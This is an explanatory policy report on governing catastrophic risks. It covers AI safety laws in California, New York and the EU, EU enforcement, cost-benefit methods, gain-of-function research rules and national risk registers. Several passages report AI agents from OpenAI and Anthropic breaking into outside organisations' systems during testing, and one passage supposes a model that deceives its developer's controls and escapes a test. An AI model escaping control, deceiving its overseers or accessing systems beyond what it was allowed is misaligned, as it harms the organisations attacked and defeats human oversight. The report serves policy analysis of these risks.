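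Toh and Jain conclude that computing power should set "a floor, not a ceiling", and that tests for dangerous capabilities should carry more weight when officials decide how tightly to control a model. The laws already work roughly this way, since the compute limit only determines which companies have to assess their models. If the limit catches a harmless model, the company has to do some extra paperwork, so a rough proxy is tolerable. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, and the European law is better designed to prevent that. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can also change the limit. California's officials can only recommend a change to the legislature, and only from January 2027.

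### What a company has to publish and report

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a frontier safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, reduces risks and secures its unreleased models. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally.

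| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, or designation |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of yearly sales |

California and New York both require a warning within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York goes further in a few places. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers owners, addresses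 and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the company doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

Neither state sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, but both make it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework. If a company publishes a trigger level and carries on when a model reaches it, the state's attorney general can sue. This is a direct legal remedy for decoupling, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is harder to break. A company may also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its implied commitment to pause, if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

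The definition of a reportable incident has gaps too. California requires reports when unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, causes death or injury, and when a catastrophic risk materialises. Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. The developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception against the developer's controls, the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Many near misses could therefore go unreported, although they are some of the best evidence available about a disaster that has never happened.

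OpenAI addresses both California's and the EU's requirements in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, and calls the risks in both laws "systemic". OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law for the American business, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks, is responsible in Europe, so officials know which company must answer their questions. OpenAI has also promised to review the framework every year and to consider every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs updating.

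The framework mentions incidents with more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in damage. That wording omits serious injuries, which California's definition includes, though OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the state defines them. The legal figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, yet the second and third tiers for biology closely follow that policy's High and Critical thresholds, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The third tier for hacking matches the voluntary Critical threshold. The laws changed what OpenAI has to document and who must receive it, but apparently not how capable a model must be before the company acts. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the voluntary policy "the foundation" of its approach and said that the new document applied the relevant parts to its legal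 obligations.

OpenAI also has to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, and will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It publishes no figure for those levels. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which the EU includes but California does not, and calls its approach exploratory. It prefers to watch for manipulation after release, so no test result for manipulation would delay a model.

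### Enforcement by the European Commission

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office could only engage with companies informally. It gained the power to compel them on 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can now demand information, inspect models and restrict their sale (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). A company with yearly sales of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The office's powers do not yet cover some older models, because those on the market before August 2025 have a transition period (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

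The office immediately had a case to examine. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 31 July. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that in August the Commission took its first regulatory step under the law by sending requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

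OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the office's scientific advisers held a special meeting on models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

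The outcome of the investigations may depend on how the Act defines a "general-purpose AI model". The definition, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the law therefore does not cover them. But Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* includes a duty to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording supports both readings, and which one applies may depend on whether the models being tested were already on sale.

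The AI Office also has limited staff for such cases. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, while a single company may release several models in a month. If the companies win the argument about research, those 40 people will have little power over a model before its developer puts it on the market, including during testing, when both of the summer's break-ins happened.

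## Cost-benefit calculations in governments and foundations

The laws on advanced AI require companies to assess catastrophic risks but don't specify how much anyone should spend to reduce them. Treasuries and regulators usually approach such questions with cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million, so someone who cares only about the average result should pay up to $10 million to remove the risk.

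Analysts assign deaths a monetary value using the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people pay for small improvements in their own safety, such as smoke alarms, or from the extra wages employers offer for dangerous work. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks and is not the value of any particular person's life.

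If a programme cut every American's risk of death by one in a thousand, it would save about 330,000 lives in expectation, worth about $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. Few government programmes cost nearly that much. But the method is less reliable for larger cuts in risk. For a cut of one in a hundred, it implies that each person would pay $100,000, which is more than a year's average output per American, and nobody has observed people making such a choice.

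### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use these standard methods to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The best-known longtermist argument holds that the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else. Shulman and Thornley think a government that accepted this argument would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would not keep it in office. They therefore count only American lives in their own calculation.

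They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

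They propose reducing this risk through prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They project that the programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

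Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate agencies had to use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With inputs they consider more realistic, the benefits exceed the cost by a factor of 20.

### Testing the two weak inputs

Shulman and Thornley take the value of a life and the discount rate from official practice, but their figure for the programme's effect comes from a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that match the available evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", but they have not measured the effect. A sceptical treasury official can instead calculate the smallest effect that would justify the programme's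 cost.

| Inputs | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut that repays $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points |
| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $1.6 trillion | 0.025 points |

In the first row, the programme has to remove about 3% of the risk that Shulman and Thornley assume. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme has to remove a third of it with the same money, which is much harder. Forecasters' estimates differ by about a factor of ten, so the baseline matters, even though Shulman and Thornley are right that it need not be exact.

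Their costs also match their risks poorly. AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk, but only about $10 billion is spent on it, while roughly $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion goes to biological threats. With the inputs in the table's first row, the biological spending has to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.046 percentage points. That is about 15% of a decade's share of Ord's 3%, though Ord's figure leaves out pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects.

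Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the biological part. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. One or two events in a century are little evidence, but an official can check them, and the argument doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented.

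The AI part has no such record. Its $10 billion would pay for itself by lowering the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but the money could also do harm. Research meant to make AI controllable might also make it more useful and speed up its development. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge a similar problem with the nuclear weapons measures they list, whose effects experts dispute. When an official does not know whether a measure raises or lowers the risk, multiplying the estimated effect by 330 million people only makes the uncertainty larger.

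### What American agencies have to count

US agencies that propose major regulations must submit a cost-benefit analysis to the White House. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised its instructions for these analyses for the first time in twenty years. The new version, *Circular A-4* (2023), states in a footnote that, when a rule might prevent a catastrophe, "it may be appropriate" to count the long-run effects on future generations as well as the immediate victims.

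Several general instructions in the circular mattered more for catastrophic risk than the footnote did. OMB told agencies not to leave out an effect merely because they were very unsure of its size. It also warned them against relying on a worst case alone, which doesn't show how likely other outcomes are. It recommended looking for "switch points", the values at which a rule stops being worthwhile. The table above gives switch points for Shulman and Thornley's programme.

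The circular also set a default discount rate of 2%. The National Law Review reported that the circular dropped the old 7% rate and let the rate for distant effects fall gradually from 2.0% to 1.1%. For disasters far in the future, the choice of discount rate can matter more than the probability. A loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now counts as about $138 billion today at a constant 2%, but only $1.2 billion at 7%.

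In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the draft's footnote but asked OMB to require agencies to consider long-run effects. They also asked it to state that very unlikely catastrophes count among the "important" and "likely" effects that an analysis must cover. The final version kept the footnote's permissive wording, but under its general rules, agencies were to look far enough ahead to cover all important effects and not stop early because later effects were uncertain.

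The revision applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The restored text does say of later generations that "today's society must act with some consideration of their interest". It tells agencies to present a range of plausible scenarios when they cannot estimate probabilities. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, complains that it explains neither how to construct the scenarios nor what to do with them.

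Farber suggests, among other methods, giving explicit weights to the best and worst cases. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can tell which is right. An official who gives the worse model a weight of 0.7 would treat the harm as 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1, or $7.3 billion. Farber presents the weight as a measure of caution, not of belief, but the arithmetic is the same as for an official who thinks the worse model is 70% likely to be correct. Stating the weight lets others see the official's judgement, but the method provides no evidence for choosing 0.7 over another weight.

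A separate document, Circular A-94, covers direct federal spending. It is more relevant to Shulman and Thornley's programme, which is mostly spending. OMB made similar changes to it in 2023. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, noted that this revision remained in effect although the one for regulations did not. Circular A-94 was still in use in 2026, when OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updated the rates for some kinds of analysis.

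### The legal obstacles to a catastrophic-risk rule

Better instructions would help only after an agency had decided to act. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that the main obstacle is procedural. When an agency proposes a rule, a White House office checks its cost-benefit calculation, and a court may later decide whether the rule was "arbitrary or capricious". Nobody has to do that calculation for a rule that no agency proposed. Courts generally do not hear complaints that an agency should have worked on something more valuable, and they often strike down rules that exceed the powers Congress has granted. With catastrophic risks, the most harmful decision is usually to do nothing, which neither the White House office nor the courts generally review.

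Livermore therefore proposed that the same White House office search for worthwhile measures across the government, take public comments and recommend new laws where agencies lack authority. The office did something similar on a smaller scale under President George W. Bush, when it sent "prompt letters" urging agencies to consider particular rules that appeared to be worth their cost.

An agency that proposes a rule must still defend its numbers. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. If an agency does not round down, a tiny probability that no judge can verify may decide whether the rule passes a cost-benefit test. For example, the legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion,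 a rule with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth $600 million.

Even for a well-studied danger, the expected loss can depend heavily on how likely extreme outcomes are assumed to be. Climate scientists estimate about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely, but if extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve implies, the chance of warming above ten degrees exceeds 1%. Both assumptions fit the central estimates equally well, but they imply very different expected losses because most of the expected damage comes from extreme warming that nobody has observed.

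Phillips-Robins concludes that agencies should still calculate costs and benefits because, as Karger also argues, every decision assumes some probability. But they should also explain in words why the measure is likely to work. This explanation would also help in court, because a judge cannot test a probability of one in a million but can ask whether the agency considered the evidence, answered its critics and gave reasons that connect the rule to the danger.

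### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones considers the national budget as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. The comparison is suggestive at best, because people could see the virus killing those around them and knew that staying at home would slow it.

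Jones's model adds what the comparison lacks, an assumption about how well the money works. People give up some consumption now to improve their chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. A simplified version shows how the answer arises:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ·exp(−α·x)]

Here δ is the original risk, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is total spending per person, and α measures how effective the spending is. As with the Dutch dikes, spending should rise until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of safety. If V is the value of a statistical life, that happens at:

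x = ln(V·δ·φ·α) / α

Suppose, with invented values, that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that V is $10 million. If each $2,000 spent per person halves the removable risk that remains, the best total to spend is about $8,200 per person, or about 1% of output each year for ten years. If each halving costs more than about $35,000 per person, the best amount to spend is zero, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

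Jones's fuller model behaves similarly. Under many of its assumptions, the United States should spend at least 1% of its output each year on reducing the risk, even if people don't care about future generations. That would be around $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's programme includes about $1 billion a year for AI. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley priced research projects that someone could fund now, whereas Jones asked how much a country should be willing to pay if effective measures existed. Jones's model cannot establish whether $300 billion a year of useful work on AI safety is available, and nobody has shown that it is.

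### A test case: engineered influenza

In 2011 research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Supporters said the work would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared a laboratory accident might start a pandemic. The research should have been well suited to cost-benefit analysis, because it was a specific activity, governments funded it and laboratories had kept records of accidents.

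In December 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated that each laboratory had a yearly chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of causing a pandemic. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that an infected worker would start a widespread outbreak, which they put at between 5% and 60%.

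Fouchier replied in 2015 with a calculation for the Rotterdam laboratory, where staff wore respirators, used sealed cabinets, were vaccinated, and had access to antiviral drugs and quarantine. He reduced the risk for each protection and concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The table uses the same range of death tolls for both estimates, from 20 million to 1.4 billion, and values each life at $10 million.

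| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | Below 0.05 |
| Expected loss a year | $20 billion to $14 trillion | Below $500,000 |

The result of the cost-benefit analysis depends entirely on which probability the official accepts. Under the first estimate, no plausible benefit could justify a single laboratory, while under the second, the research would be worthwhile if it produced half a million dollars' worth of knowledge a year.

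Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory should be safer than average. But multiplying the reductions together assumes that the protections fail independently, and a careless worker or a faulty building may cause several to fail at once. The calculation may also be wrong, as Ord and colleagues warned about safety calculations for particle colliders. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier's reasoning is flawed, and that the true yearly risk would then be one in 10,000. That possibility alone adds a yearly risk of one in ten million, more than 3,000 times the risk Fouchier calculated. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is weaker in applying the average record of many laboratories to a few unusual ones, but it is based on actual infections.

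In October 2014, before either estimate appeared, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause followed accidents involving anthrax and smallpox at federal facilities. The government then commissioned a risk-benefit study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in 2016. Gryphon lacked the data on human error needed to estimate the absolute probability of a pandemic, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It assessed the benefits qualitatively. Officials could therefore use the study to identify which experiments added most to the danger, but not to determine whether any of them was worth doing.

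The government's scientific advisers concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight, and the rules that followed focused on defining that share. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause and introduced a review of work expected to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", one likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent. The review exempted vaccine development and the surveillance of natural strains. Reviewers had to find that a project's benefits justified its risks, but the department did not set a limit on acceptable risk. Only a handful of projects ever reached the reviewers.

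The advisers recommended a wider definition in 2023, and the White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition covered many kinds of infectious agent, and the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Officials had not issued a replacement policy by the September 2025 deadline.

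The definitions in these policies affected which research could proceed far more than the risk estimates did. None of the policies adopted Lipsitch and Inglesby's probability or Fouchier's, and the work a laboratory was allowed to do changed each time officials redefined the category, although nobody had produced a new estimate of the risk. A definition is practical because a grant officer can apply it to a proposal without choosing between two estimates that differ by a factor of millions. But whoever writes the definition still judges which risks are worth taking, and can do so without stating a probability that others might challenge.

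### How foundations compare risks

A foundation has more freedom than a government agency. It needs no statute, faces no judicial review and can fund work that most voters would consider eccentric. It also has much less money, so its main question is which grant would do the most good with the next dollar. Funders in effective altruism can define their three criteria, importance, tractability and neglectedness, as factors that multiply:

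good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done by an extra dollar, because the intermediate units cancel. A problem that scores zero on any factor is therefore a poor choice, however well it scores on the others. Adding the ratings instead could still give such a problem a high total.

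A hypothetical $5 million grant would fund the development of a better way to detect engineered viruses. If engineered pandemics carry a 0.3% risk of catastrophe over the next decade, solving 1% of the problem removes 0.003 percentage points of risk. The field already spends $100 million, so the grant increases its resources by 5%. The project has a 10% chance of success, and success would remove 0.1% of the risk, so on average the grant solves 0.01% of the problem and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.00003 percentage points.

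Funders can convert this into a cost per unit of risk reduced. At that rate, reducing risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $1.7 billion, compared with $40 billion under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions about their programme. If other donors raised the field's budget to $500 million, the same grant would increase its resources by only 1%. With tractability unchanged, the cost of the same reduction would rise fivefold, to more than $8 billion. The calculation helps show which assumption matters, but the 10% and the thousandth are guesses, and an optimistic applicant could easily make both ten times larger.

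Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says that it chooses its areas of work by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Under an approach it calls "hits-based giving", it accepts that most of its ambitious grants may achieve little, provided that a few have very large successes. It also relies heavily on the judgement of staff who know a field well, rather than ranking every grant by a single formula. It divides its money among different moral outlooks so that a very large estimate of the value of the far future cannot lead it to spend the entire budget there.

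Critics object that a problem may be neglected because experienced people looked at it and concluded it was hopeless. The multiplied formula accounts for this in principle, because a hopeless problem scores zero for tractability and therefore zero overall, but tractability is the factor that funders know least about. In a new field, the people best able to judge it are often those asking for money. A foundation that supplies most of a field's income may also hear less criticism of its estimates, since its grantees have reason to avoid offending it.

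Funders also face Pascal's mugging, in which the applicant who claims the largest benefit can win almost regardless of the evidence. Phillips-Robins describes a statistical reply in which the funder combines each estimate with what is already known about similar projects, giving the estimate less weight the more uncertain it is. Suppose that comparable grants usually achieve about 1 unit of good, give or take 1. A new estimate of 10, give or take 3, should raise expectations to about 1.9. An estimate of 100, give or take 100, should raise them only to about 1.01. This method works if the funder can say what counts as a similar project, which is hard for an attempt to prevent something that has never happened.

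Foundations also judge a price differently from governments. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a very tentative figure of $200 trillion for each existential catastrophe prevented, based on rough work on biological risks. At that rate, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $20 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is about $25,000 per life saved, far below the $10 million that an American agency would pay. But GiveWell's recommended charities can save a life for around $5,000, mostly by preventing malaria and other diseases in poor countries. On these figures, a government that counts only people alive today should buy the risk reduction, while a foundation that does the same should fund those charities first. The foundation might choose differently if it also counted the future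 generations that extinction would prevent.

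## National risk registers and emergency plans

Cost-benefit tests help officials decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster. Governments must also prepare for the disasters they fail to prevent, so many keep a national risk register, which lists serious emergencies and scores them by likelihood and impact. The UK Government's current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

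### From a danger to a plan

Officials first ask departments, scientists and outside specialists which risks to include in the register. A risk qualifies if it could do substantial harm nationally and is "acute", meaning a distinct event that calls for an emergency response. Each risk is assigned to an owner who is accountable for it, usually the department that handles the subject day to day. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), this lead department assesses the risk and makes sure that someone has planned the response and recovery.

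The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of the event that the government will plan for. Every owner must do this because nobody could compare one department's worst case with another's best, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

The previous edition of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes a pandemic scenario in which half the population falls ill. Of those who fall ill, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a country of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario assumes no success in slowing the disease, so it is not a forecast.

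The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For deliberate attacks, the period is two years because such threats change faster. Analysts estimate the likelihood of these attacks by weighing the attackers' intentions and abilities against the weaknesses of their targets. The owner also scores the impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines the scores into one number. The table gives the 2025 edition's scales for likelihood and two of the impact measures.

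| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

After outside experts have challenged the scores, officials place each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. In 2026 a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5, the maximum, for impact. So does a failure of the water supply, whose impact score the government raised to 5 after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

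A high score does not oblige anyone to spend money. Officials use the scenarios to set planning assumptions, then check whether the country could cope. In 2026 they did this for 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team tried to find fault with the results. Many plans cover consequences common to several disasters, such as mass casualties or power loss, so that responders can use them whatever the cause. In England, 38 local forums of emergency services and other responders plan for their own areas.

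Exercises test the plans. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise so far, took place over three main days and involved ministries, the devolved governments, local forums, businesses and charities.

### Where AI and slow-moving risks appear

The grid mostly excludes AI, which the government classes as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are in the same class. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020 and now have a separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It covers 26 risks and gives no probabilities, on the grounds that probability scores work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems.

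The document's entry on AI discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and an international arms race, and mentions that advanced AI might help someone design a biological weapon. It has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. In response to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include one, the responsible minister wrote that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already included one (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The guide to the July edition still describes AI as a chronic risk and does not list loss of control among the new risks. Departments must instead explain how AI could worsen acute risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

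The distinction makes sense for pollution or an ageing population, which no emergency service can respond to. It suits AI less well, because an AI system that escaped its developer and attacked a power grid would be a distinct event, and officials would have hours or days to respond. Unless the science department's register leads to the same steps, other departments and local forums have no published worst case for that event to plan around.

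Climate tipping points, at which gradual warming triggers an abrupt and lasting change, raise a similar problem. When asked how the 2025 register had accounted for them, Jarvis (2025) answered in *Climate Change* that the register focuses on acute events likely within two to five years, and that officials consider how longer trends might affect those events. A collapse that is unlikely before 2031 but likely by 2060 does not obviously fit this approach.

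### How the largest risks fall off the grid

The forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how an extreme risk scores on the scales. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, an average of about 0.025% per five-year period. The table compares this risk with the official pandemic scenario, with an assumed likelihood of 10%, and with two invented events. It counts only British deaths, because the register mainly scores harm within the UK, and assumes that the number of deaths determines the impact score.

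| Event | Chance in five years | British deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 10% | 840,000 | 84,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Flood (invented) | 20% | 100 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Industrial accident (invented) | 0.1% | 1,200 | 1.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.025% | 67 million | 17,000 | 1 | 5 |

Extinction falls in the same square as the industrial accident, although its expected deaths are about 14,000 times higher. The top impact score covers any event that kills more than 1,000 people, so a bad accident can get the same impact score as extinction. Multiplying the likelihood and impact scores to rank risks would give the flood 12 and extinction 5. The experts' higher forecast of 3% averages about 0.19% per five years, which would still put extinction in the lowest likelihood band, even though it implies nearly 130,000 expected deaths, more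 than for the pandemic.

The short period also understates a danger that is growing. Suppose that a technology poses no risk for ten years and then a 1% risk every year. Its five-year likelihood is zero, yet the chance of disaster within 30 years is about 18%. *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers* found that registers for public health emergencies most often cover the next five years, as the British one does. That is long enough for deciding how many masks to store, but too short for deciding whether to begin a programme that will take 15 years.

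Some registers also exclude events below a minimum likelihood. The British scale has no such minimum, but its method has a similar effect because risk owners discard "highly unlikely" versions of an event before they write the scenario. A pandemic that kills a third of the population can therefore be left out even though the register lists pandemics. The public version also omits some sensitive subjects. Its entry on nuclear miscalculation covers only a case that does not involve the UK or its allies.

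In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson ranked six hypothetical risks by expected deaths, then varied the scenario, time horizon, discount rate and decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. In their summary of the work, they also describe two risks that sit close together in the high-priority corner of a grid, although one has 20 times the expected deaths of the other.

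They then checked five countries' assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophes. Norway's mentioned that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not describe the global consequences. Kevin Kohler's separate study of nine assessments reached a similar result. Boyd and Wilson suggest that officials may not know about these risks, may see no way to reduce them, may have chosen to neglect them, or may regard them as a global rather than a national problem. Interviews support part of this explanation for Britain. Drawing on conversations with 12 civil servants, Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is low or hard to estimate.

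Boyd and Wilson propose replacing the grid with a list of risks ranked by expected harm, after a public debate about the assumptions. To the objection that catastrophic risks are too uncertain to include, they reply that registers already include uncertain risks. For example, Switzerland put the yearly chance of a particular solar storm at one in 80 in 2015 and one in 1,700 in 2020. This is a fair reply, but the same uncertainty is a problem for their list, because the storm's expected harm would have fallen by a factor of 21 between editions only because the estimate changed. Showing the range for each risk would make the list less misleading, though harder to read.

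Stored food and working communications would save many lives in a disaster that killed a tenth of the population or ruined several harvests. A defender of the grid could add that registers exist to guide emergency responses and nobody can respond to extinction, but that argument does not apply to these survivable disasters. Planning for common consequences helps in such disasters only if the plans are large enough, and planners size them by the worst cases in the assessment.

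### The American alternative

The United States chose which hazards to assess by the scale of harm they could cause. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department, which published its assessment in 2024. The centre assessed six hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, AI, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. It judged that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the following decade.

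Britain would class AI and climate change as chronic risks, and would give a supervolcano a very low score over five years. The American approach includes all three in one document because it starts with threats that could devastate a large part of humanity and covers a 30-year period.

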